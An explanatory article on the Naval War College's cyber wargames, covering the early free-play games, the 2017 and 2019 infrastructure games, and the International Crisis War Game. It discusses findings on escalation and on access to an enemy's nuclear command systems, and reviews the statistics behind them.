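# The Naval War College wargames on cyber operations and crisis escalation

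## Which cyber wargames did the Naval War College run, and what did the early ones find?

From 2017 the US Naval War College, a school of strategy for military officers in Newport, Rhode Island, ran a series of wargames to learn how people use cyber operations in an international crisis and how they react when an adversary uses them. Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, researchers at the college, built the games. Their best-known result comes from the International Crisis War Game, first run in November 2018. *A Lot of Cyber Fizzle But Not A Lot of Bang* (2022) reported that players used cyber operations often but that this did little to make the crisis more violent. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), the same three researchers studied what happens when the target is an enemy's nuclear command system. The college also ran several looser games before the International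 Crisis War Game or soon after it, and their results are more mixed than the title of the 2022 paper suggests.

A cyber operation uses computer networks to spy on, disrupt or damage an adversary's systems, or to shape what people believe. Examples include reading a foreign ministry's email and shutting down a power station. Lin pointed out in *Escalation Dynamics and Conflict Termination in Cyberspace* (2012) that spying and sabotage rely on the same ways into a network and the same weaknesses in it. They differ only in what the planted software does, and an intruder can often change that remotely. A government that finds foreign code in its power grid therefore cannot easily tell whether whoever planted it is spying or preparing to cut the power.

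Escalation means a rise in the violence or scope of a conflict, such as a move from sanctions to air strikes or from conventional to nuclear weapons.

A wargame is an event in which human players make decisions in a scenario, under rules, and face consequences within the game. In the Newport games, players took roles such as defence minister or bank executive and argued over what to do. By custom the home side is "blue" and the adversary "red", while a "white cell" of organisers decides what happens as a result of the players' moves, which is called adjudication. In a free-play game, which is meant for exploration, the players may choose any action. An experimental wargame repeats one scenario many times and varies one or two features at random between teams, so that the organisers can compare results. The International Crisis War Game was experimental, while the earlier games were only partly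 experimental or not experimental at all.

### Why analysts expected cyberattacks to start or widen wars

When Schneider began to work on the subject in the early 2010s, people feared that the technology itself would cause conflicts that would not otherwise happen. She recalled the reasons in The Record's interview *Wargames director Jackie Schneider*. Victims often could not be sure who had attacked them, so they might hit back at the wrong country. Attacks also looked fairly easy to carry out, and access to a network could be lost quickly. A planner can keep a bombing plan for later use, but a target network changes constantly, and an attack that worked two hours ago may fail when the order comes. A leader who has access to an enemy's air defences during a crisis therefore has a reason to use it before it disappears.

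Lin described how two countries could slide into a fight that neither wanted. One side might take a step that it considers mild but the other considers grave, which he called inadvertent escalation, or a third party might attack one country and make the attack look like the work of another. He also described a more ordinary case, in which criminals and hobbyists probe a country's networks every day. In a tense period, "Blue" finds some of these intrusions and, already believing that "Red" is hostile, easily finds evidence that seems to confirm Red's guilt, whether or not Red did anything. Seven years later, one participant reported something similar from Newport.

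Other researchers shared this worry. Libicki (2012), in the RAND Corporation book *Crisis and Escalation in Cyberspace*, judged that the United States was increasingly likely to face a cyber crisis. Buchanan and Cunningham (2020), in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, examined how American and Chinese leaders think about cyber operations and how their forces prepare for them. They concluded that they could not dismiss the risk of inadvertent escalation in a crisis between the two countries, mainly because break-ins that prepare for a future attack look so much like espionage.

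By then, though, the record did not fit this fear well. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, placed themselves among the pessimists but found no case in which a state had answered another state's cyberattack with armed force, even after Russia cut off electricity in Ukraine in winter and North Korean malware disrupted British hospitals. The closest case was an Israeli strike on a building used by hackers from Hamas, which is not a state. In June 2019 President Trump called off air strikes on Iran and allowed a cyberattack instead, and Iran did not respond with violence. Healey and Jervis took this to mean that in quiet times cyber operations relieve pressure by giving leaders a way to act without killing people. They expected the effect to reverse in an acute crisis, when there are more chances to misread a move. Acute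 crises between major powers are rare and mostly secret, which is much of the reason to study them through games.

### The team and its institute

The college set up the Cyber and Innovation Policy Institute (CIPI), now associated with the series, in August 2018, after the team had run its first game. In 2017 Schneider and Schechter belonged to the college's Center for Cyber Conflict Studies. Schneider directed that year's game and led the analysis, Schechter was lead designer, and Shaffer ran the logistics. Naval War College's *Cyber and Innovation Policy Institute holds 1st war game with unique twist* (2018) describes the International Crisis War Game of November 2018 as the institute's first. Naval War College (2019) called the Defend Forward game the third infrastructure game "held by" CIPI, a count that must include at least one game from before CIPI existed. Schneider has since moved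 to the Hoover Institution at Stanford University and taken the crisis game with her. CIPI still runs games on other subjects. Naval War College's *Cyber & Innovation Policy Institute Holds Multilateral Undersea Infrastructure Wargame* (2026) reports that about 20 American, Australian and Japanese participants played one on undersea communications cables in March 2026.

### Six free-play games, 2011–2016

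Before building her own games, Schneider reviewed six that the Naval War College had already run. *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons* compares these strategic free-play games, which took place from 2011 to 2016 and each involved 150 to 200 US government experts and senior leaders. The adversary, players, crisis intensity and available cyber tools varied from game to game.

The players' behaviour hardly changed. In five of the six games, they launched offensive cyber operations only after conventional weapons had caused destruction. They were more willing to put forces on nuclear alert than to launch a cyberattack or even a cyber propaganda campaign, citing the risk of escalation. Some said that a cyberattack could "lead to nuclear war".

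The blue teams were just as restrained when the adversary launched cyberattacks. It launched large ones in all six games, some with nuclear effects in allied countries, and no blue team chose to respond. The organisers had told the players who was responsible, which Schneider thought should have primed them to retaliate. One player said of an attack, "this is cyber—it's different psychologically."

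Players held back from cyberattacks for fear of provoking a violent response, yet did not respond violently when they were the victims. Schneider treated these as separate puzzles and offered several explanations, without claiming that the games could show which were right. Americans may hold back from using cyber operations because their own society depends heavily on networks and their conventional forces are strong enough to make the risk unnecessary. Or they may have extended the taboo on nuclear weapons to cyber operations, because US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, also shaped early thinking about cyber operations, and talk of "strategic" cyber weapons encouraged the comparison. They may not have retaliated because a country as strong as the United States can absorb the damage. Another possibility is that a virtual attack doesn't produce the gut reaction that a bomb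 does. This explanation has the widest reach, since if it is right, people in other countries should show the same restraint.

The restraint stayed the same even though the adversaries in these games differed greatly in strength, so Schneider concluded that it came from within the American teams rather than from enemy threats. That is a reasonable reading, but every player was American and all six games took place under President Obama, whose administration was cautious about cyberattacks. The sixth game shows how much one person can influence the outcome. The leader of the blue team chose to "escalate to dominate", opening with cyberattacks on military and domestic targets and following them with a large conventional offensive. Schneider took this as a warning that a president more willing to take risks might not show the same restraint.

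### The 2017 game: how bad does a cyberattack have to be?

If even nuclear effects in an allied country drew no response, it was unclear what would. In its policy at the time, the US government promised to act against cyberattacks that amounted to a national security incident, but it did not define that threshold. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2017), in *Navy-Private Sector Critical Infrastructure War Game 2017*, tried to find it among the operators of power stations, banks, hospitals and other critical infrastructure, whom an attack would hit first.

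About 125 players met on 10 and 11 July 2017. The game focused mainly on a private-sector cell of company leaders, while other cells represented state and local government and the federal government. On the first day, the attacker was a hostile state without nuclear weapons that was short of oil because of an embargo. On the second, it was an extremist group. The organisers planned 66 attacks across 14 sectors, 33 for each day, with effects ranging from lost data through physical damage and deaths to a release of radiation. They randomised the order because a steady rise in severity might have pushed players towards escalation. They told everyone at the start who the attacker was. According to the report's table, eight of the 66 attacks never reached the players because of something the players had done.

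The companies mostly focused on themselves. Of all actions by the private sector and by state and local government, 44% were internal and 23% were public relations. Another 16% were requests for emergency management, and 1% were requests for retribution, which covered punishment, retaliation and strikes on the attacker's cyber forces.

That last number is easy to read too much into, because the players ran utilities and city agencies, and most of their actions in the game were not requests to the federal government. Schneider's first summary, *Cyber Attacks on Critical Infrastructure* in War on the Rocks, counted almost 50 requests for government aid. Three of them asked the Department of Defense to retaliate after major attacks on the electric and nuclear sectors, which is still a small share, at about 6%.

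The federal players proposed retaliation without being asked. The Department of Defense and Cyber Command, the military's cyber arm, were "highly proactive" in putting forward both conventional and cyber options, and other players said afterwards that they appreciated it. The report also briefly mentions the federal cell's "great use of conventional military power" on the first day compared with the second. The team had not designed the game to study federal decisions and did not analyse them in detail. The 1% therefore shows what infrastructure companies want from their government in an emergency, but is poor evidence that a government under cyberattack would refrain from retaliating.

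In surveys at the end of each day, the organisers asked what had made an attack a national security incident. The most common answer was the size of the effect, which 46% of respondents chose on the first day and 50% on the second. Fewer chose the attacker's identity, at 23% and then 11%. Players also gave a lot of weight to knock-on damage. Attacks on the chemical sector killed six people on the first day and attacks on the energy sector killed four, but players picked energy more often because a loss of power spread to every other industry.

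Players seemed to give little weight to financial losses. When pressed in the discussion at the end of play, none could name a financial loss large enough to count as a national security incident. Attacks had closed the banks and stock markets completely on both days, and the report says that only 7–8% of respondents considered this one. That figure is weaker evidence, because players could tick several sectors and the report's chart shows percentages of responses, not of people. With 14 sectors, an even spread of ticks would give each about 7%, so finance was chosen about as often as the average sector.

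In the same discussion, players said that any death from a cyberattack would cross it, but their moves did not reflect this. Schneider and her co-authors sorted the actions by the effect that prompted them and found no significant difference between virtual damage, physical damage and loss of life. Only attacks with nuclear effects stood out, and the statistical evidence for that is weak. The report labels the comparison with physical damage significant at .05, but its p-value is .0598, which is above the cutoff. The comparison with loss of life is significant, at .0320, and the one with virtual damage is not, at .09. Players did not request retaliation in response to nuclear effects. Their responses were 25% internal steps, 25% public relations and 50% emergency management, a split that as few as four actions could produce.

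### The 2019 game: Blue attacks first

In 2018 the Department of Defense adopted a strategy called "defend forward", under which the military would disrupt hostile cyber activity at its source, even in peacetime. Supporters expected adversaries to back off, but Healey and Jervis noted that adversaries might instead take it as a challenge. The Naval War College's *Defend Forward* (2019) reports on a game that tested the strategy on 25 and 26 July 2019 with more than 100 participants. About 50 business people ran four fictional banks and four fictional electric utilities, while experienced officials played the government of Blue, a country modelled on the United States. A team of cyber, military and regional experts played the adversary, Red, whereas the white cell had controlled the adversary in the 2017 game.

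The game had three moves. The first covered 180 days of ordinary rivalry, the second covered the 30 days before an election in Green, and the third covered the 30 days after it. Green was an ally of Blue, and Red wanted to keep Green's government friendly. Each side began with hidden access to the other's networks, including its electricity system.

In the first move, before any crisis, Blue's government launched cyberattacks on Red's finance and energy infrastructure and began information campaigns aimed at leaders in Red and Green. Red held back from further attacks on Blue's infrastructure and concentrated on Green's election. In the second move, Blue stepped up its cyber operations. Red's meddling backfired, and Green elected the candidate friendly to Blue. In the third move, Blue scaled back its cyber operations and sent teams to help its allies defend their networks, but by then tensions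 and hostilities between Blue and Red had risen significantly in other domains. It is unclear from the report how much of that rise came from the cyberattacks.

The executives liked the idea of operations that would disable Red's hackers, but they worried about their own government's habit of attacking Red's banks and power companies to deter Red. They thought these attacks could start an escalation more harmful than the original intrusions.

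Joe Weiss, an engineer who specialises in industrial control systems, played in the game and described it in Control Global's *The gap between war games and reality* (2019). Malware turned up in the control networks of all four utilities but caused no outage and damaged no equipment. The players assumed that Red had planted it. The utilities cut their outside connections at great expense, and the players for the Department of Defense took offensive action against Red. Weiss wrote that the responses "almost spiraled out of control". After the game, the players learned that the malware was "noise", background activity that the organisers had added to imitate the criminals and amateurs whom companies face every day, and had not come from Red.

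The official report does not mention this mistake, but it does say that the organisers revealed the source of only some attacks and that players found state activity hard to tell from noise. A second participant, the lawyer Robert Kang, remembered events differently. In ACC Docket's *How Cyber Wargames Help Businesses and the US Government Protect National Security*, he described early, "easy-to-spot" attacks by Red on nearly every major bank and utility, followed by a measured counterstrike by Blue. According to him, the counterstrike startled Red into leaving civilians alone but also shook financial markets. Perhaps some of the early attacks Kang attributed to Red were the noise that Weiss describes. In any case, Blue's suspicion had some basis, since the organisers' secret briefing for Red gave that team access to the utilities' control networks from the start.

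Either way, Blue's conduct looks very different from that of the 2011–2016 teams, which held back cyberattacks until armed conflict had begun and never responded to the ones they suffered. A change in policy may be part of the reason. Offensive cyber operations needed the president's approval under Obama, but the Trump administration had since delegated much of that authority to Cyber Command. The game itself surely contributed too, since players could see from its title which strategy to try. The absence of a war shows little, because Red had instructions to avoid armed conflict with Blue.

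Weiss's account matters most because it describes players who had to work out who had attacked them. Analysts had feared cyberattacks largely because a victim might blame the wrong country, but the organisers of the earlier games removed that danger by naming the attacker. Schneider has since argued that doubt about a cyberattack acts as a buffer, because tracing what happened gives people time to cool down. In July 2019, if Weiss is right, doubt did not slow Blue's players, who settled on the obvious suspect and attacked. The college ran this game only once, so we can't tell how often other Blue teams would have done the same.

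## How did players use cyber operations in the International Crisis War Game?

Unlike the Defend Forward game, the International Crisis War Game was easy to repeat because it was short, needed little equipment, and gave every team the same crisis. Schneider and colleagues list two small runs before the first Newport session in November 2018, one in Bangkok that May and one at the Naval Postgraduate School in California that September.

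### A three-hour session

A facilitator opened each session with a scripted briefing and then split the players at random into teams of four to six. Each team acted as the cabinet of a fictional country, Our State. Its members decided who would be head of state, minister of defence, minister of state, economic adviser and intelligence adviser. Teams of six also had a national security adviser. The roles carried no extra authority, and all players received the same facts about the economies, armed forces and cyber capabilities of Our State and its neighbour, Other State. The two countries were equals, each with an advanced economy, a strong military and nuclear weapons.

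In Scenario 1, Other State tried to seize the Gray Region, a semi-autonomous part of Our State where many people are ethnically Other State. Other State stirred up an uprising in the region, and its security forces appeared there. It mobilised on land and at sea, declared the region its own, and said it would protect its territory by any means, including nuclear weapons.

The team then had to agree on a response plan. On a one-page form, the players described what they would do and what outcome they wanted, and ranked objectives such as retaking territory or deterring a nuclear attack. They also ticked any number of actions from a list of sixteen. Three were cyberattacks against civilian targets, military targets and the enemy's nuclear command system. Seven stopped short of fighting: diplomacy, economic incentives, economic punishment, information operations, intelligence, mobilising forces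 and fortifying defences. The last six were special forces operations, air attack, maritime attack, invasion, nuclear alert and nuclear attack.

Afterwards each player filled in a survey alone, which could record the views of players who had argued unsuccessfully against the group's plan. One player wrote of having been "overruled and impeached" as head of the executive for pushing to use nuclear weapons.

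In Scenario 2, Other State had invaded Our State and mobilised its nuclear forces, and the players learned that it was considering using them first. The team wrote a new plan and the players took another survey.

Nobody played Other State, and there was no adjudication, so teams never found out what their plans had achieved. Scenario 2 began the same way for every team, whatever the team had done in scenario 1. The organisers had written the crisis to become more violent between the two scenarios, so the players could not have prevented it.

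### What differed between teams

The organisers varied only what they told each team about nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems through which leaders order and direct nuclear forces. A team with an "exploit" could disable Other State's NC3 with a cyberattack. A team with a "vulnerability" learned from its intelligence service that Other State could do the same to Our State. The organisers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions: exploit only, vulnerability only, both or neither.

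| What the team had | Teams in scenario 1 | Teams in scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit and vulnerability | 30 | 26 |
| Exploit only | 27 | 24 |
| Vulnerability only | 30 | 23 |
| Neither | 28 | 24 |

Every team received one handout on the exploit and one on the vulnerability, so a team without an exploit read that it had no access to Other State's NC3. The exploit would probably work and would stop Other State from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Other State might not be able to trace it until much later, but the team could not know how long its access would last. The organisers described the vulnerability in almost the same words.

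A real nuclear power would be this exposed only if it had built a highly centralised system with very few backups. Schneider and colleagues deliberately chose this worst case. Earlier research had found that cyber operations rarely change how people behave. If the researchers had tested a weak cyber weapon and found no effect, critics could have said that a stronger one would have mattered. Finding no effect with a nearly ideal weapon would be much more convincing.

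### Who played

The 2023 paper reports 580 players and 115 teams, in twelve iterations at eleven locations between May 2018 and May 2020. Its table lists thirteen dates and 117 groups, and the paper does not explain this small discrepancy. The second scenario has 97 teams because twenty of the groups, including all of those at Newport in November 2018, played only scenario 1.

About 71% of the players were American and 73% were men. More than half had at least fifteen years of professional experience, and 18% were students or at entry level. About 15% called themselves cyber experts and 16% nuclear experts. The mix varied widely by location. Players in Norway and Argentina were mostly naval officers, while those in Bangkok were Indian and Pakistani experts who played at the end of a round of unofficial talks. At Sandia National Laboratories, the players were nuclear engineers and people starting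 careers in nuclear policy. Players in the online game ranged from students to a former head of state. The Hoover Institution says over 600 people played in total. It has stopped collecting data and now offers the scripts, maps and surveys to teachers.

These players were a far more varied group than the American officials of 2011–2016, but they were not a random sample. Most came because a host institution had invited them or because they were already at an event. The organisers advertised an "international crisis" game to avoid pushing people towards cyber operations, but some advertisements mentioned new technologies, including cyber. People who came for that reason may have been more willing than most to select cyber operations.

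### Why the designers chose control over realism

Schneider and her co-authors used neither a live opponent nor a white cell to rule on the results, so that they could compare plans directly. Either one would have led the teams into different crises after the first move. The researchers also limited each scenario to a single move so that they could repeat the game easily. They worried at first that players with one move would do rash things that they would never do in a crisis that continued. They worried less after seeing that many plans contained "if-then" steps for what Other State might do next, and that many players who had not used their exploit in scenario 1 said that they were saving it.

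Many players were current or former government practitioners, and the invented countries let them argue about Our State without revealing classified information about their own country. The designers also hoped to learn how people behave in crises generally, not in a war over one particular place. In the survey, 59% of players said they had thought of a real country anyway, but they named so many, including North Korea, Germany and Venezuela, that no single case could have skewed the results.

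Players also brought their own assumptions to the game. American players in particular struggled to see why a state would go to war over a semi-autonomous region with no strategic value. Many teams focused on a port in the Gray Region that appeared in the booklets but not in the briefing.

The game also simplified reality by making the two countries equally strong. This kept differences in power from affecting the comparison, but few real rivals are so evenly matched. The researchers could not add more conditions, so they asked players in the survey how they would have changed their plans against a stronger or a weaker enemy. In both scenarios, and for both kinds of enemy, at least 40% said they would have done more in cyberspace. Players were guessing about their own behaviour, but their answers suggest that the game may understate how much countries of unequal strength would use cyber operations.

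The researchers got something close to a laboratory experiment that still held people's attention. They gave the same scenario to one group as an online game and to another as an ordinary survey, then tested whether people had understood it. The players answered correctly 97.5% of the time and the survey respondents 73%. This shows that players pay closer attention, though people can understand a scenario perfectly and still behave differently in a real crisis.

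### Substitute, support or complement?

In their 2022 paper in the *Journal of Global Security Studies*, Schneider and colleagues used games with more than 500 players to study the role of cyber operations among a state's other tools. They set out three theories.

Cyber operations may substitute for force. A state that wants to stop a factory can hack it instead of bombing it, and may get a similar result at less risk. If leaders think this way, cyberattacks should replace air strikes and crises should become less violent. Fischerkeller (2022), in *What Do We Know About Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises?*, warned some policymakers who find this idea attractive not to rely on it, because two nuclear-armed equals have never used cyber operations against each other in a military crisis and the research gave no grounds for confidence.

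Cyber operations may instead make other tools work better. For example, an air force might use a cyberattack to blind enemy radar before its bombers arrive. If cyber operations are used this way, cyberattacks and conventional attacks should increase together, and a cyberattack would be more a sign that war had begun than an alternative to it.

Under the third theory, cyber operations are a new and separate way to influence or coerce an adversary. A government would use them as a complement to its other tools, to get results that those tools could not produce.

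Before war, players used cyber operations mainly to shape narratives, as a complement to diplomacy. Once war had escalated, they used them mainly to support military operations. Neither use had much influence on the overall violence of the crises, which is what "fizzle" in the paper's title refers to.

### What the plans contained

Counts in the 2023 paper, which come from the same series of games, illustrate this pattern. In scenario 1, teams relied mostly on diplomacy and sanctions, and they mobilised troops and strengthened defences without counter-attacking. Cyberattacks on military targets appeared in 40% of the plans and on civilian targets in 30%. A third of the teams put nuclear forces on alert, but none launched a nuclear attack. Almost a quarter of the plans contained the words "status quo", and only three teams suggested using the crisis to improve on it.

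As an example of shaping narratives, one team aimed to "create leverage over Other State by having a stronger narrative", namely that Other State had deliberately escalated the situation by organising a riot. The team also planned to apply diplomatic and economic pressure while keeping the army on the defensive along the border. Three in ten of the scenario 1 plans mentioned international support.

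After the invasion in scenario 2, 88% of the plans included special forces operations, 85% included air attacks and 78% included maritime attacks. Cyberattacks on military, civilian and nuclear command targets also increased. But only 37% of teams invaded Other State in return, and although 81% put their nuclear weapons on alert, 9% used them.

These numbers are strong evidence against the substitution theory in wartime. Only 15% of the scenario 2 plans left out air attacks, so cyberattacks can have replaced them in very few cases. The scenario 1 numbers are less decisive. A team that hacked military targets and kept its aircraft on the ground may have been adding pressure to its diplomacy or choosing hacking as a milder kind of attack, and it would have ticked the same boxes in either case.

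The boxes on the form also leave some doubt about how far players used cyber operations to shape narratives. The form lists "information operations" separately from the three kinds of cyberattack, and a team could run a publicity campaign without breaking into anything. The finding therefore depends on how the researchers read the written plans, or on whether they counted information operations as cyber.

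The game's design limits the finding about violence. The researchers randomly assigned only access to NC3. Every team had the same ordinary cyber forces and could use them as it pleased, so the game can't compare cabinets with and without them. The evidence that ordinary cyberattacks add little violence is that teams chose them freely in both scenarios, and that the level of force followed what Other State had done. That reading is sensible but weaker than a result from a randomised comparison. It also concerns only what Our State's leaders decided to do, since there was no Other State team to provoke. The results were more worrying for the exploit against NC3, the one cyber weapon that the researchers did assign at random.

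Still, players in the 2011–2016 games mostly held back cyberattacks until the shooting had started, whereas four in ten teams in the International Crisis War Game planned to hack military targets while most teams still hoped to avoid serious fighting. Attitudes may have changed as cyber operations became more common. The players were also different, and so was the crisis, which began with the seizure of the players' own territory. The two sets of games don't show which of these differences mattered most.

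The theory that cyber operations support conventional force fits real wars less well than it fits the game. *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia's Invasion* (2022) found that countries mostly use the two independently, partly because they are hard to coordinate and partly because they serve different political purposes. The game leaves out the difficulty of coordination. A team could combine a cyberattack with an air raid by ticking two boxes, whereas a real military would have to get into the right network and keep its access until the aircraft took off. The teams' plans are therefore better evidence of what leaders would like cyber operations to do than of what their forces could do.

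### Why cyberattacks may not make people angry

Schneider told The Record she had a "hunch" that cyberattacks drew a muted response because they take time to trace. Even in the worst case, someone has to work out whether the failure was an attack, an accident or a broken part. She thinks this work distances victims emotionally from the event, which leaves room for more rational choices.

A survey experiment she ran with Sarah Kreps is consistent with this. As Fischerkeller describes it, people read about a cyber, conventional or nuclear operation against an American power plant and then considered escalating by the same means. They were far more reluctant to escalate by cyber means. The result shows that people treat cyber operations as a separate category, but it doesn't show that emotion is the reason.

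The International Crisis War Game also cannot show whether a lack of emotional reaction explains restraint, because its players were not reacting to a cyberattack. They faced an uprising and an invasion, and the vulnerability was only a warning of what Other State could do. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) lists the lack of an emotional reaction as one of several reasons that scholars give for restraint. Another is that cyber operations widen the space for bargaining by giving leaders more options before they resort to force, and even a very angry leader could use those options.

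If the distance comes from something basic in how people react, experts should feel it too. Schneider told The Record that cyber experts and nuclear experts played the crises "very similarly". The cyber experts differed in details, such as calling up the Reserves or the National Guard to strengthen defences at home, which would not occur to most other players. This similarity is encouraging for anyone who wants to apply the results to real governments, but the games are not a strong test of it. Cyber experts made up 15% of the players, fewer than 90 people across 115 teams, and each plan was a group decision in which one specialist could easily be outvoted. The 2023 paper leaves a closer study of expertise to future research.

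In *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), a Texas National Security Review podcast interview, Schneider said that uncertainty about cyber operations made her players confused and anxious and slowed them down. But she said they often became more certain and confident when she gave them cyber capabilities of their own.

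## Did access to an enemy's nuclear command system change the result?

The exploit, a means of disabling Other State's nuclear command system, mattered more than any other capability. The organisers gave it to about half the teams, and in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider and colleagues found that every team that used nuclear weapons had the exploit. This is the main qualification to the "fizzle" finding, but it is not an independent test. Both findings come from the same series of games, so anything unusual about the players could have affected both papers.

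### Three predictions about fear and confidence

American governments have worried about hackers in their nuclear command, control and communications system (NC3) since 1983, when the film *WarGames* led President Reagan to order a review. Even so, in 2017 the United States began a modernisation that devotes more than $77 billion to replacing analogue equipment with digital technology. Most researchers expected cyber threats to NC3 to make nuclear war more likely, but they disagreed about how.

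Many analysts thought that uncertainty would cause pre-emption, a first strike by a country that expects to be hit. A government that learns of a vulnerability in its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) can't be sure that it could still retaliate after an attack, so it may fire while it can. If so, teams with only a vulnerability should be the quickest to use nuclear weapons. Others thought that uncertainty would make leaders careful, so vulnerable teams should use nuclear weapons less than teams with neither a vulnerability nor an exploit, a cyber weapon for attacking the enemy's NC3. The paper's remaining hypothesis is that leaders who are too confident in a cyber weapon may use it and then go further, into counterforce attacks, which aim to destroy or disable the enemy's nuclear forces. Teams with an exploit would then be the most aggressive.

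The two cards were worded almost identically. The relevant difference is that the exploit card presented the high chance of success as a fact, while the vulnerability card presented it as Other State's own assessment, which Our State knew only through its spies. The vulnerability card also said that it was "unclear how to mitigate" the weakness.

The organisers deliberately made both the vulnerability and the exploit stronger than is realistic, so that a finding of no effect would be convincing. This worked well for the vulnerability, because even a nearly total threat to their own NC3 did not push teams into a nuclear first strike. But the exploit did have an effect, and that result is harder to apply to real crises because a less reliable exploit might not have tempted any team.

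### What the teams did

| What the team had | Nuclear alert, scenario 1 | Cyberattack on NC3, scenario 2 | Nuclear attack, scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% (5 of 24 teams) |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% (3 of 26) |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | just over 30%, counted together with "neither" | 0 of 23 |
| Neither | 28% | just over 30%, counted together with "vulnerability only" | 0 of 24 |

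In scenario 2, almost 90% of the teams with an exploit put their nuclear forces on alert. Across all teams the share was 81%, which implies that about three-quarters of the teams without an exploit did so. Teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to put their forces on alert.

The results count against the theory that fear leads to pre-emption. Other State had invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first, yet no team with only a vulnerability used nuclear weapons. No team in any group cited fear about the vulnerability in its plan as a reason for a nuclear attack.

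The evidence that vulnerability makes leaders more careful is weaker than it looks. Teams with neither card never used nuclear weapons, so vulnerable teams could not have used them less. In scenario 1, the two groups also went on alert at the same rate. The evidence for restraint is the vulnerable teams' lower rate of alert in scenario 2 and what players said about their motives.

### How much could be chance

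There were only eight nuclear attacks, and the body of the paper gives percentages without significance tests. The published group sizes allow a rough check with Fisher's exact test, though this calculation is not from the paper. The test gives the probability, p, of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one if the exploit made no difference.

For the teams with only an exploit, five of 24 against none of the 24 teams with neither card gives a two-sided p of about 0.05. For the teams with both cards, three of 26 against none of 24 gives about 0.24, which is no evidence of an effect. Combining all the teams with an exploit, eight of 50 against none of the 47 without one gives about 0.006. This last comparison is the most relevant because, under the theory of misplaced certainty, any team that holds an exploit should be more aggressive. It is fairly good evidence that the exploit mattered.

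The finer comparisons are weak. If one of the five exploit-only teams had decided differently, p would have risen from 0.05 to 0.11. The count may also be off by one, because the paper gives 9% as its overall figure for nuclear use, but eight teams out of 97 is 8%. The difference between 21% and 11% does not show that having a vulnerability of one's own makes an exploit less dangerous, because chance would produce a gap that large almost half the time. In scenario 1, about 22 of 57 exploit teams went on nuclear alert, against 16 of 58 others, and chance would produce such a gap about a quarter of the time.

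Fisher's test also assumes that the teams are independent, but teams in the same session often had players from similar backgrounds. In Argentina, where most players were naval officers, eight of the twelve teams had an exploit, compared with four of thirteen at Newport in August 2019. If one group was more willing to use nuclear weapons than the other, that difference could look like an effect of the exploit. Schneider and colleagues have posted their replication files on Harvard Dataverse, so another researcher could compare teams within sessions.

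Individual temperament may also have played a part. In a March 2022 *Foreign Affairs* article, Schneider wrote that a minority of players would escalate whatever the organisers gave them. Presumably some of these players were on teams without an exploit, where their teammates overruled them every time. The exploit may have worked partly by giving such players a better argument, though the paper does not test this.

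### Why players used the exploit

In scenario 1, 45% of the exploit-only teams used the exploit. After Other State invaded, most teams that had an exploit used it. In both scenarios, the reason players gave most often was to limit Other State's ability to launch a nuclear attack. Many also called the exploit a "less escalatory option". They considered it covert and hard to trace, and some teams grouped it with special forces raids as milder than an air strike. Players also knew that the access might not last.

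An enemy probably would not see it the same way. A government that lost contact with its nuclear forces in the middle of a war could reasonably conclude that a strike on those forces was about to follow. Players also wanted the exploit to stay secret while showing the enemy what they could do. "Try to keep undercover, but our goal is to show we can defend ourselves," one team wrote. These aims conflict because the enemy has to know about an attack to learn anything from it, and once it knows, it can start to repair the damage.

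Many teams planned to follow the cyberattack with a strike on the nuclear forces. The researchers found 43 teams that discussed counterforce in their written descriptions from scenario 2. Twenty relied only on the cyberattack against NC3, nineteen combined it with attacks by other means, and four planned only attacks by other means. The organisers had given none of those four an exploit. One exploit-only team intended to disable Other State's NC3, destroy its nuclear weapons with conventional attacks, retake the lost territory and force a surrender. Another planned to launch the cyberattack and then threaten a nuclear attack unless Other State withdrew within three hours.

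The figure of 39 out of 43 overstates the link between the cyberattack on NC3 and other counterforce plans. The cyberattack itself counts as counterforce, so the 20 teams that relied on it alone are among the 43 by definition. The two choices still tended to go together. Of the 23 teams that planned other kinds of attack on nuclear forces, 19, or 83%, also planned the cyberattack, compared with about 60% of all teams in scenario 2, by the paper's percentages.

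The pairing also doesn't show which decision came first. A team that had already decided to disarm Other State would naturally use every tool it had. Random assignment could settle this if teams with an exploit planned more air and naval strikes on nuclear forces than teams without one. The paper reports that exploit-only teams did, but doesn't give the percentage for each group.

### Was it overconfidence?

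Schneider and colleagues think that players trusted the exploit too much. Their best evidence comes from teams that had been told on their card that they had no exploit. Just over 30% of these teams, or about fifteen, still included a cyberattack on NC3 in their scenario 2 plans, and many made it central. The form may have encouraged this, because it listed the attack among the sixteen options every team could tick. But a team with neither card that planned to "deter nuclear attack by cyber attack on nuclear C3" was relying on an exploit it did not have.

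Overconfidence is harder to prove in teams that had the exploit, because they had read that it would probably work and planned accordingly. No one adjudicated the moves, so the exploit never failed and no team's confidence proved misplaced. The researchers instead point out that players believed in the exploit but sometimes played down the vulnerability, and that some planned to patch a weakness they had no known way to fix. The wording of the cards may explain part of this, since it is sensible to doubt a second-hand report more than a plain statement of fact.

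A simpler explanation is that most players believed both cards. Those who thought they could disarm the enemy attacked, and those who thought the enemy could disarm them held back. If so, an exploit would be dangerous even when leaders judged it correctly.

The researchers had not expected players to give the exploit so much more weight than the vulnerability, and they called for new games that vary the exploit's strength. Schneider told the Texas National Security Review that she began this work convinced that uncertainty would be the main path to war. She now thinks leaders are more likely to escalate deliberately when they feel certain about an enemy's weak points.

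### Restraint, and launch without the leaders

Among players whose teams had only the vulnerability, 60% in scenario 1 and 48% in scenario 2 said that it restrained their nuclear use. Some doubted that their weapons would work. "We didn't think we'd be able to with their cyber exploit," one explained. Such doubt is different from caution in the face of uncertainty, and it would give an enemy little protection if the weapons did work.

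In scenario 1, teams with both cards used the exploit about half as often as the exploit-only teams, which suggests that fear of a similar attack held some of them back. In scenario 2, when the crisis was worse, 92% of them used it. One team wrote that it had to assume its own NC3 was compromised and would therefore attack Other State's "to buy time in preventing nuclear attack". That is pre-emption out of fear, though with a cyber weapon instead of a nuclear one, so the theory that fear makes leaders strike first was partly right.

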